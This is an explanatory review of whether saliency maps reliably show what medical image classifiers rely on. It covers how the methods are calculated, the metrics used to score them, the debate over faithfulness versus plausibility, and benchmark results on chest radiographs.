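# Reliability of saliency maps in medical imaging

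## What a saliency map is and how it is scored

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that scores each region by its supposed influence on a neural network's prediction. Many papers call it a heat map because software usually colours it from blue for low scores to red for high ones. In medicine, the image may be a chest radiograph, a scan or a photograph of the retina, and the prediction is that a finding such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart is present. Developers show the map beside the prediction, hoping that a clinician will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image.

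Researchers have disputed since about 2019 whether that hope is reasonable, partly because the term "saliency map" covers many calculations that measure different things about a network, and because the usual scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same map.

### From a radiograph to a score

A saliency map is usually computed from a classifier, a model that outputs a score for whether a finding is present. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes how each layer of such a network slides a set of small learned filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. A rectifier, or ReLU, then sets the negative responses to zero, and some layers also keep only the largest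 response in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. Successive layers respond to larger and more complex patterns on coarser grids.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a typical network for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. It takes a radiograph shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels. The last convolutional block outputs 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The network averages each map, and a linear layer (a weighted sum plus a constant) converts the 1,024 averages into 14 scores, one per finding. A final function converts each score into a probability between 0 and 1, and the finding counts as present if the probability passes a threshold the developers chose.

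None of this requires anyone to mark where the disease is. During training, a loss function compares the predicted probabilities with the image's labels, which state only which findings are present. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. For the public NIH ChestX-ray14 collection, which Chapagai and colleagues used, software extracted the labels from the written reports on 112,120 radiographs. This is far cheaper than having radiologists draw on every image, and much of the appeal of saliency maps is that they seem to provide locations without that expense.

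Averaging over the grid discards position, so a strong response near the left shoulder adds as much to the score as an equal response at the base of the right lung. Training can therefore reduce the loss using any pattern that predicts the label, wherever it appears in the image. The pattern may be diseased tissue, or it may be a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as a scanner marking.

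### What each method measures

The oldest and simplest method reuses backpropagation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, held the trained weights fixed and differentiated the score $S_c$ for class $c$ with respect to the pixels of the image $x$:

$$M_c(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The reasoning behind gradient maps starts from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel serves as that pixel's weight. A plain gradient map therefore measures local sensitivity, meaning how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

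An input can contribute to a model's output even when small changes to that input have no effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. The same could in principle happen with an unmistakable pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), if the score is so high that changing any single pixel doesn't shift it.

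Plain gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative jumps about between images that no human could tell apart, and proposed to average it over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

SmoothGrad measures average sensitivity in a small neighbourhood of the image. The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues chose noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and about 50 copies, largely by looking at the results.

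Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the plateau. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, fades it gradually into the real image, and adds up the gradients along the way. For pixel $i$ and network output $F$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The values over all pixels sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, so each one is a share of the difference between the outputs for this image and the baseline. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a pixel as black as the baseline gets exactly zero, even if it affected the network's output. Air is dark on a radiograph, and a pneumothorax is air that has escaped into the space around the lung, so the choice of baseline matters for saliency maps of pneumothorax.

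Guided backpropagation, described in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes the backward pass. At every rectifier, it discards the signal wherever the gradient coming back is negative or the value going forward was negative. This keeps only evidence that raises the output and produces crisp pictures. It is harder to say what the pictures measure because, as Springenberg and colleagues point out, the result is no longer a true gradient but what they call an "imputed version".

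Medical papers turn most often to Grad-CAM, which works on the last feature maps rather than the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each feature map $A^k$ a weight. It is the average, over the map's $Z$ cells, of the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to the value $A^k_u$ in cell $u$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_u}$$

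They then add up the weighted feature maps and drop whatever is negative, on the ground that negative cells probably belong to some other class:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A high value marks a cell in which features that raise the class score are strongly active. In a network that ends in averaging and one linear layer, like the one above, the map is little more than the class score divided among the grid cells. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply this map by the one from guided backpropagation to get fine detail that still depends on the class. The product is called Guided Grad-CAM.

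Grad-CAM maps are coarse because the network's last feature maps are small. In the VGG and AlexNet networks of the original paper, they measure 14 by 14 cells. When the map is stretched over a radiograph about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels across and covers about 20,000 pixels. Interpolation between the cells gives the overlay smooth contours, which look like the outline of a structure but contain no detail finer than the grid. A round nodule 50 pixels wide fills about a tenth of one cell. If only that cell is active, the brightest point of the stretched map is at the cell's centre, wherever the nodule is within the cell.

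XRAI ranks regions of an image. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, built a toy function of two equally important pixels and found that integrated gradients can give one of them zero, because the fade from the baseline passes through images far from the one being explained. Sums over larger regions were more reliable. XRAI therefore cuts the image into overlapping segments at six scales and computes integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline, which removes the penalty on dark pixels. It then adds segments one at a time, each time choosing the one with the most attribution per unit of area. The order in which segments are added is the ranking.

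The remaining methods change the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used, slides a grey square across the image and records the probability of the class at each position. It directly measures the effect of hiding a patch, which is close to what most people imagine a saliency map shows. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an image with a hidden patch may resemble nothing in the training data, and the probability may drop for that reason alone.

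LIME divides the image into small patches of similar pixels, blanks random selections of them (1,000 times per image in the set-up of Chapagai and colleagues), and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Each patch's score is its weight in this linear model, which imitates the network only locally. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cost sharing. It switches features one by one from a background value to their real value, and a feature's score is the average change in output when it is switched, taken over every possible order. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, so in practice everyone approximates the average. Chapagai and colleagues drew 100 samples per map, with 50 other radiographs as the background.

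Even the methods with the cleanest mathematics can give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit the whole increase to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value, and so sets the output, all along the straight path from baseline to input. Shapley values credit each variable with half, because the output rises only when the second variable is changed, and each variable comes second in half of the possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective". Two maps of the same radiograph can therefore disagree without an error in either calculation.

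Software also processes these numbers before a reader sees them. It may show absolute values or keep the sign, may cut off extreme values, and usually rescales each map to its own range. A rescaled map has a red area even when the network gave the finding a probability near zero, and red in one patient's map does not mean the same as red in another's. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), a study of phone screens, points out that *XRAI* values cannot be compared between images. Values from DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, can be compared because they sum to the predicted probability.

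### Expert annotations and the scores built on them

To check a map against the disease, researchers need an expert annotation, which is a box, outline or point that a specialist draws to show where a finding lies. Boxes are quick to draw but include healthy tissue. An oval lesion fills only about 79 per cent of the tightest box around it, so even a map that traced the lesion perfectly would not match the box perfectly. Outlines, also called segmentations, avoid this problem but take much more work. A point marks the most representative spot of a finding but doesn't show its extent. Chapagai and colleagues used boxes for radiographs from two sites and outlines for those from a third, where separate radiologists had also placed points. Those points provide a human benchmark because they can be scored in the same way as a map's peak, by whether they fall inside the outline.

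Localization is how well the highlighted region matches the expert annotation. The most common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 to 1, and mIoU is its mean over a set of images. A saliency map has graded values, but IoU requires a region with a definite edge, so someone has to choose a threshold, and that choice changes the IoU. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15 per cent of the map's maximum.

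The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is the share of cases in which the map's highest point falls inside the annotation. It does not require a threshold, and it measures nothing else about the map.

A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), treats each pixel's value in the map as a prediction of whether that pixel belongs to the finding. Pixels above a chosen threshold count as highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the finding, and recall is the share of the finding's pixels that are highlighted. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered step by step.

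Suppose a lesion fills 4 cells of a grid and the thresholded map covers 12 cells, including 3 of the lesion cells. The two regions together cover 4 + 12 − 3 = 13 cells.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 3 / 13 | 0.23 |
| Precision | 3 / 12 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Hit | Is the peak in one of the 3 shared cells? | Yes or no |

This map scores poorly on IoU but decently on recall. The pointing game counts it as a complete success if its brightest cell is one of the three in the lesion. If the threshold is raised until only 4 cells remain, including those 3, IoU rises to 3/5, or 0.60, even though the map itself has not changed.

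AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is closely related to AUPRC. It measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 0.5 for chance. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, preferred AUPRC for scoring pixels because most of a radiograph is not lesion. In an image of 10,000 pixels with a lesion of 100, a map might highlight 1,000 pixels, including the whole lesion. It wrongly marks only 9 per cent of the healthy pixels, which is the error rate used in AUROC, but its precision is low because only 10 per cent of the pixels it highlights are lesion. The chance level of AUPRC is the finding's share of the image, here 0.01, so the same AUPRC can be a good result for a small nodule and a poor one for an enlarged heart.

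Another score, the structural similarity index (SSIM), needs no annotation. It compares two images by their luminance, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. Researchers use it to compare two saliency maps, but it does not measure whether either map is correct.

### Localization, stability and faithfulness

Localization compares a map with the disease, while stability compares it with other maps to test whether it stays the same when something changes that should not matter. Arun and colleagues separate two kinds of stability. Repeatability is the similarity between maps from two separately trained models of the same architecture, and reproducibility is the similarity between maps from models of different architectures trained for the same task.

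Two networks trained from different random starting weights may reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts of the image, in which case their saliency maps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree, but treat agreement as desirable. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to draw the same maps for two networks that give the same output for every possible input. This narrower condition is hard to dispute, because such networks compute the same function and any difference between their maps would come from how the networks were built.

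A saliency map is faithful if it shows what the model relied on. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a fully faithful explanation would describe the entire model and be unreadable, so every usable map gives up some faithfulness for legibility. Faithfulness is also the hardest of the properties to test, because no expert can draw the correct map for comparison. Researchers instead test it indirectly, by comparing the map with an occlusion map or by replacing the model's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes, as it should.

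A plain gradient map is faithful in the sense that it records the exact derivative of the model's score with respect to each pixel. The derivative measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, but a clinician takes the map to show which pixels the model relied on, and sensitivity does not always imply reliance.

A map can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. Arun and colleagues mention the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax and which therefore tends to appear on radiographs labelled with one. A classifier could learn to detect the tube, and a faithful map of that classifier would highlight it. If most of the tube lay outside the radiologist's outline, the map would score badly on localization, even though a hospital would want to know that the classifier relies on the tube. Conversely, a method that mostly traces the edges in a picture would return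 nearly the same map for any model, so its maps would be very stable but would give no information about the model being examined.

Plausibility is whether a map looks right to an expert, whatever the model relied on. A clinician can judge this by looking at the map. Localization scores in effect measure plausibility too, because they compare the map with an expert's drawing. Inferring faithfulness from plausibility requires assuming that the model relied on the same signs as the radiologist, which the training labels do not guarantee.

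## Three views of what saliency maps are good for

Researchers draw different lessons from the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Defenders think the maps are still a useful check on a classifier, while critics think clinicians should not rely on them. Other researchers object that both sides usually count agreement with an expert as success.

### The maps as a cheap check

The argument for saliency maps is that they give a radiologist something to inspect besides a probability. Deep networks are called "black boxes" because nobody, including their designers, can follow the steps from image to score. Saliency maps also need no annotation and work on existing classifiers. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, which is sceptical overall, describes the maps' purpose as checking whether a tool focuses on relevant or irrelevant parts of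 an image.

A well-known early example is the pneumonia classifier that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, later extended to 14 findings. The paper's opening figure shows the network taking in a radiograph and producing a probability together with a map. To draw the map, Rajpurkar and colleagues used class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM:

$$M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} f_k$$

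Here $f_k$ is the $k$-th of the last feature maps and $w_{c,k}$ is its weight in the final layer for the finding $c$. In a network like this one, which ends in averaging and one linear layer, Grad-CAM produces the same map divided by the number of grid cells, with negative values set to zero. CheXNet shrinks each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves feature maps of only 7 by 7 cells.

The evidence that these maps point to disease is a figure with six examples, captioned by a practising radiologist. The classifier was right in all six, and the captions say it found the disease, for instance two masses in a patient with lung cancer. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not score the maps against expert annotations. One of the six patients has a pneumothorax and a chest tube. The caption says the model detected "the abnormal lung", but the map's grid is so coarse that it would be hard to tell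 whether the model relied on the lung or on the tube lying over it.

By 2020, papers on chest radiographs routinely included saliency maps. *Deep Learning for Automated Screening of Tuberculosis from Indian Chest X-rays* (2020) provides them so that radiologists can check which part of the image led to a right or wrong prediction. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) presents Grad-CAM maps as a sign of clinical promise, although in one example the map for pleural effusion highlighted an unexpected area.

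The system in *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020) generates saliency maps as its last step. In one case, the classifier gave a low probability to consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but the map for consolidation highlighted the correct area. The paper concludes that the classifier was wrong and that the map showed the evidence. This treats the map as a second detector of disease, but a map can be used to check the classifier only if it shows what the classifier did.

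Clinical systems also use saliency maps. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* reports that post-hoc explanations, which are computed after a model is trained, dominate current clinical AI, and it includes gradient-based saliency maps and class activation mapping among them. However, Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair*, cite an analysis that found that explainability varied substantially among the systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

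Developers can also use saliency maps to find faults before any clinician sees the model. The radiology researcher John Zech describes one such fault in the post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*. He and his colleagues trained a network on pooled radiographs from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. The network learned to recognise which hospital system an image came from, because that alone improves a guess about pneumonia. This advantage did not carry over to a new hospital.

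Zech and colleagues also noticed a network picking up the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of x-ray equipment. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, severely criticises post-hoc explanations but grants that "even an explainable model" would have revealed this fault. The example favours saliency maps because an overlay can mark where a word is printed, whereas a difference in overall contrast between two hospitals' images has no specific location to mark.

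Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept the critics' main objection that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts often give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgement, and their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that are literally false.

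On this account, a doctor needs a functional understanding of the system, including the ability to predict how its output would change if the input changed. A doctor who can do this has some grasp of what causes the output and can decide how much weight to give it. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a trial in which radiologists did better with maps than with the classifier's output alone.

In addition to maps, they want clinicians to receive what they call institutional explanations, which cover who built the system, how, and with what safeguards against bias. They answer the objection that explanations cause overconfidence by saying that human explanations do so too and that designers can limit the harm, for example by requiring doctors to record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

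One of their footnotes describes a difficulty for this defence. A manager rejects an upgrade and cites the budget, but the real motive is fear for their own position. The budget may be a good reason, but knowing it does not help predict what the manager will do if more money becomes available. Similarly, if a map highlights a collapsed lung when the classifier relied on the chest tube, it would give the doctor a decent reason to accept this diagnosis but would not help predict the classifier's answer for the next patient, who has no tube. Functional understanding therefore seems to require a fair amount of faithfulness.

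### The maps as unfit for clinical reliance

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that completely matched the model's computation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. If a simpler explanation is right nine times in ten, the user does not know when it is wrong, and so cannot fully trust either the explanation or the model.

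This argument works best against methods such as LIME, which approximate the network. A gradient map records one property of the network exactly but leaves out nearly everything else. Rudin's other argument is that such a map shows which region affected the network's output, but not how the network used that region. For example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look essentially the same on a photograph of a husky. Similarly, a bright patch at the base of a lung could mean that the classifier responded to fluid, to infection or to the edge of the diaphragm.

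Rudin therefore objects to demonstrations that show maps only for the correct label, as CheXNet's six examples do. The maps for the other labels might be identical, even in a model that is always wrong, and a reader would not know. The paper on pneumonia in children did better by printing maps for both of its classes.

Rudin proposes using models that are interpretable from the start, with their form restricted so that people can follow them. In complex domains, such a model might work by comparing new cases with known ones. Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, though many researchers assume it exists, and reports never having found a high-stakes application that required a black box.

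The claim is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. Rudin also suggests a rule against deploying a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

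Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, think that the grounds for trusting a system have to come from validation, meaning thorough tests on many different populations. As Hatherley and colleagues report the argument, explanation differs from justification, because even a perfect account of how a classifier reached its output would not establish that the output is true. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore reassure a doctor without giving any grounds for reassurance.

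Some arguments against explanation appeal to medical custom. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research hub, lists the argument that evidence-based medicine is empirical and does not always need to understand mechanisms. *To explain or not to explain?* reviews the argument that clinicians may care less about how information arose than about whether its source is trustworthy.

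Several of these critics worry that saliency maps give false reassurance. *Don't ExplAIn yourself*, tkukurin's notes on a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, records the warning that people overtrust a machine when they expect it to reduce risk. A map could easily create that expectation, because it looks like a safety feature. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes a 2021 article in *Science* by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing the black box better. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that developers turn to explanations to restore confidence in models that may fail in new settings, and risk adding another layer of uncertainty. Elangovan and Ting point out that two cleared devices could make identical predictions but show doctors contradictory rationales, only because they used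 different saliency methods.

Validation has its own gap because it measures average performance. If a classifier is right for 90 patients in 100, the doctor still doesn't know whether a particular patient is one of the other ten. An explanation of the individual prediction is supposed to help with that. A classifier that relies on a shortcut would also score well at hospitals where the shortcut happens to work, which is why the critics insist on testing in diverse populations.

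More narrowly, Arun and colleagues recommend using a segmentation or detection network when the desired output is the location of a finding. In their experiments, these networks located disease on chest radiographs better than saliency maps did. Segmentation networks learn from outlines and detection networks from boxes, so their training directly rewards the correct location. Arun and colleagues note that saliency maps were never meant for locating findings, and they consider it dangerous that clinical researchers use them this way.

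The advice to use a separate segmentation network seems sound for anyone who wants to find disease, though it brings back the cost of annotation. It does not help a developer check whether an existing classifier relies on scanner markings, because the segmentation network cannot explain the classifier's score.

The critics also disagree about what should replace the maps. Babic and colleagues hold that the black box remains the basis for decisions because it is typically the most accurate model, but Rudin denies that there is such a trade-off between accuracy and transparency. A hospital that followed Rudin would look for a transparent classifier, while one that followed Ghassemi and colleagues could accept an opaque classifier with strong validation.

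### Agreement with experts as the wrong test

Defenders and most critics of saliency maps judge a map by how closely it matches the radiologist's outline of the lesion. But if a classifier relies on a shortcut instead of the lesion, a faithful map should miss the lesion, and a map that matched the outline would hide the classifier's fault.

This argument's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness came into medical imaging from work on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that conflating the two is dangerous. They describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its explanations of another model's decisions can sound excellent, although nothing ties them to how that model decided. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found the same warning in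 several papers, and also found that researchers often present a few reasonable-looking examples as evidence.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, criticize the use of IoU and the hit rate, which they class as measures of plausibility. They think researchers borrowed these scores from the evaluation of predictions, where comparing a model's output with human labels makes sense. They argue that a saliency map should instead be judged against the classifier's decision process, which may differ from a radiologist's. They compare an explanation method to a microscope or an MRI scanner, whose purpose is to show what is there, whether or not anyone expected it.

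Jin and colleagues also make the point in causal terms. The model and the saliency method together produce the map. Its plausibility then depends on the map itself and on human expectations, while its faithfulness depends on the map and the model. They argue that, for a given map, plausibility provides no further information about faithfulness.

That conclusion holds only if human expectations are otherwise unrelated to how the model works. Training labels often come from radiologists' reports, so a good classifier may well have learned some of the signs that radiologists use. A map's plausibility would then be some evidence, though weak, that the map is faithful.

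Their greatest worry is a convincing map for a wrong prediction, which makes the error easier to accept. They prove that if maps are equally plausible for right and wrong predictions, a doctor who accepts the classifier's advice according to how plausible the map looks cannot, with its help, outperform both the classifier and the unaided doctor. In a simple version, the doctor accepts the advice with probability $a$ and otherwise decides alone, with the usual accuracy:

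$$A_{\text{team}} = a\,A_{\text{AI}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{doctor}}$$

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two accuracies. Suppose the doctor and the classifier are each right in 80 of 100 cases and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor accepts 90 per cent of the classifier's right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones, the team is also right in 80 cases.

Now suppose that maps look worse when the classifier is wrong, so the doctor accepts 90 per cent of the right answers but only 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The doctor accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, then decides the remaining 20 cases alone and gets 16 right. The team is right in 88 of the 100 cases.

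Jin and colleagues therefore see a limited role for plausibility. They advise against choosing a saliency method because its maps look plausible, but would welcome one whose maps look plausible mainly when the prediction is correct. An implausible map would then suggest that the classifier may be wrong, which is much the same signal that defenders of the maps want.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI. During training, they rewarded it when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image matched the original map, flipped or cropped in the same way. The resulting maps overlapped the tumours more than those of an ordinary classifier did, but they showed no consistent gain in faithfulness on three tests that delete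 or restore highlighted areas and record the effect on the output.

Earlier research had shown that information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, can predict tumour type in this image collection. An accurate classifier might therefore make little use of the tumour, so a map centred on the tumour could be misleading. Akter and colleagues ask researchers to report localization and faithfulness separately. They also admit that their faithfulness tests depend on how pixels are deleted and, like occlusion, can produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on.

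Some researchers still want explanations to be plausible. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps plausibility among the properties an explanation should have because it helps people accept and interpret the explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for an explanation to be understood at all.

Jin and colleagues reply with the example of a classifier that recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A map that highlights the flower is implausible, but a short caption naming the flower makes the classifier's reasoning clear. A radiologist would understand a map captioned "scanner marking" just as quickly. But the reply depends on the caption, which ordinary saliency maps lack.

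The argument against localization scores is that a saliency map that misses the lesion may correctly show what the classifier used. But someone could defend a method that highlights arbitrary regions in the same way, so a researcher who makes this argument needs separate evidence that the classifier relied on something outside the lesion.

### Where the views part

Defenders and critics of saliency maps disagree about how well the maps locate disease on chest radiographs and other kinds of image. They also disagree about whether a map stays much the same when developers retrain the model or change the saliency method. Another question is whether the maps depend on the model and the image at all.

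Those who reject agreement with experts as a test have to show whether the map or the model is at fault when a map misses the lesion. The case for using maps in development depends on whether they expose errors and shortcuts in practice, and the case for using them in the clinic depends on whether they help doctors make better decisions. The answers affect what evidence regulators should require from medical device makers before they show a saliency map to a doctor.

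## How well the maps find disease on chest radiographs

Researchers usually test localization on chest radiographs because several hospitals have released large collections of them, some with expert annotations. In most of these tests, saliency maps located disease less well than radiologists did. The size of the gap depends on the finding and the scoring method, and part of any score reflects only where in the chest a disease usually appears.

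### A map that ignores the patient

Arun and colleagues tested saliency maps on two public collections of chest radiographs, one of 10,675 images with pneumothoraces outlined and one of 14,863 with boxes around pneumonia. About a tenth of each collection served as its test set, and these sets included 246 radiographs with a pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. The classifiers were convolutional networks of two common architectures, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. They detected both conditions fairly well, and the InceptionV3 networks reached an AUROC of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia.

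Arun and colleagues used these networks to compute plain gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. They judged each method by four criteria: whether its maps located the disease, changed when random weights replaced the learned ones, stayed similar when the same architecture was retrained (repeatability), and stayed similar when the other architecture was used (reproducibility).

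Each criterion had a passing threshold. To pass the randomization test, the map from the randomized network had to resemble the original map no more than the maps of two different patients resemble each other. For repeatability and reproducibility, the lower threshold was an SSIM of 0.5, and the higher threshold was the agreement between two separately trained localization networks.

For localization, the higher baseline was a network trained on the annotations, either a U-Net, which outlines regions, for pneumothorax or a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, for pneumonia. The lower baseline was a single image made by averaging the annotations of all patients in the training and validation sets.

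All eight methods failed at least one criterion. XRAI located disease best but failed the randomization test in both collections. The AUPRC scores for localization from the InceptionV3 networks were as follows:

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of other patients' annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
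| Network trained on annotations | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Each pixel in the averaged picture holds roughly the share of earlier patients whose disease covered that spot. The picture is the same for every test patient, so it contains no information about any particular one. For pneumothorax, it still scored significantly higher than four of the eight methods and did not differ significantly from three others, including Grad-CAM. For pneumonia, it beat every method except XRAI.

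XRAI scored a little higher than the averaged picture. For pneumothorax, its score was about 31 per cent of the way from the averaged picture's score to the U-Net's, and for pneumonia it was about 41 per cent of the way to the RetinaNet's. Its pneumothorax scores had a standard deviation of 0.240, which is larger than their mean. Since scores cannot fall below zero, XRAI must have done well for some patients and very badly for many others.

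The pneumonia scores are higher throughout, but this doesn't mean the maps are better at finding pneumonia. Arun and colleagues point out that boxes are easier to match than outlines because they have simple shapes and cover more of the image. Boxes particularly suit Grad-CAM, whose smooth blobs came second on the pneumonia boxes but are less precise when the target is a thin outline.

The U-Net and the RetinaNet had the advantage of learning from annotations, and the averaged picture also depends on annotations. But a radiologist already knows where pneumonia tends to appear, so there is little reason to think a map that scores below the averaged picture would help the radiologist decide where to look.

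Even so, a map that scores no better than the average could still contain information about the patient. For instance, it might correctly favour the left lung over the right but score no higher because it extends far beyond the lesion. Comparing the map with the average does not separate these two effects.

In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) thresholded each saliency map, drew a box from the result, and compared it with three control boxes of the same size. One was a shifted copy, one was placed at random, and one was at the centre of the image. For each finding, the map's box had to beat the best of the three controls. Because the boxes were the same size, only their position could affect the comparison.

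On the NIH collection, Grad-CAM and class activation mapping beat the control on two to four of seven findings. On CheXlocalize, a collection from Stanford Hospital, they beat it on two of eight. Three board-certified radiologists beat it on four to seven findings.

The ordinary score fails most clearly on cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Hearts are always in about the same place, and a box in a fixed position scored a perfect 1.0000, so this finding cannot show whether a map has located anything. When Qiu removed cardiomegaly, the average accuracy of class activation mapping fell from 0.490 to 0.417. Pleural effusion alone then accounted for 46 per cent of the method's advantage over the control. An average over many findings can therefore look good because of one finding that needs no localization and another on which the maps happen to do well.

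Qiu also built PACE, which multiplies the classifier's map by a second map from a separate network trained without disease labels. The second map marks areas that look unusual for their position in the chest. In the main comparison, the combined map overlapped the expert boxes better than either standard method did. However, it reflected the classifier's behavior least faithfully of the three, as expected when half of the evidence comes from another network.

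### Ten findings and five radiologists

Arun and colleagues compared the maps with other software but not with people. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) added a human comparison using the CheXlocalize dataset, whose test set has 668 radiographs from 500 patients. Two board-certified radiologists outlined ten findings on these images to create the reference. Three other radiologists then marked the same images, and their agreement with the reference was the human benchmark.

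Saporta and colleagues trained the networks on CheXpert, the much larger Stanford collection to which these radiographs belong. They used ensembles of 30 networks instead of single ones, which should reduce the effect of variation between training runs. These conditions were therefore rather favourable to the maps. They tried seven saliency methods on several architectures, and Grad-CAM generally localized best.

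All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM was 24.0 per cent worse than the human benchmark on mIoU and 29.4 per cent worse on hit rate. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

The gap between classification and localisation was extreme for support devices, such as tubes, wires and pacemakers. The classifier recognised them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the mIoU of its Grad-CAM maps was only 0.163. A device is often the most conspicuous thing on a radiograph, so the network probably used the device itself to identify it, even though the maps located it poorly.

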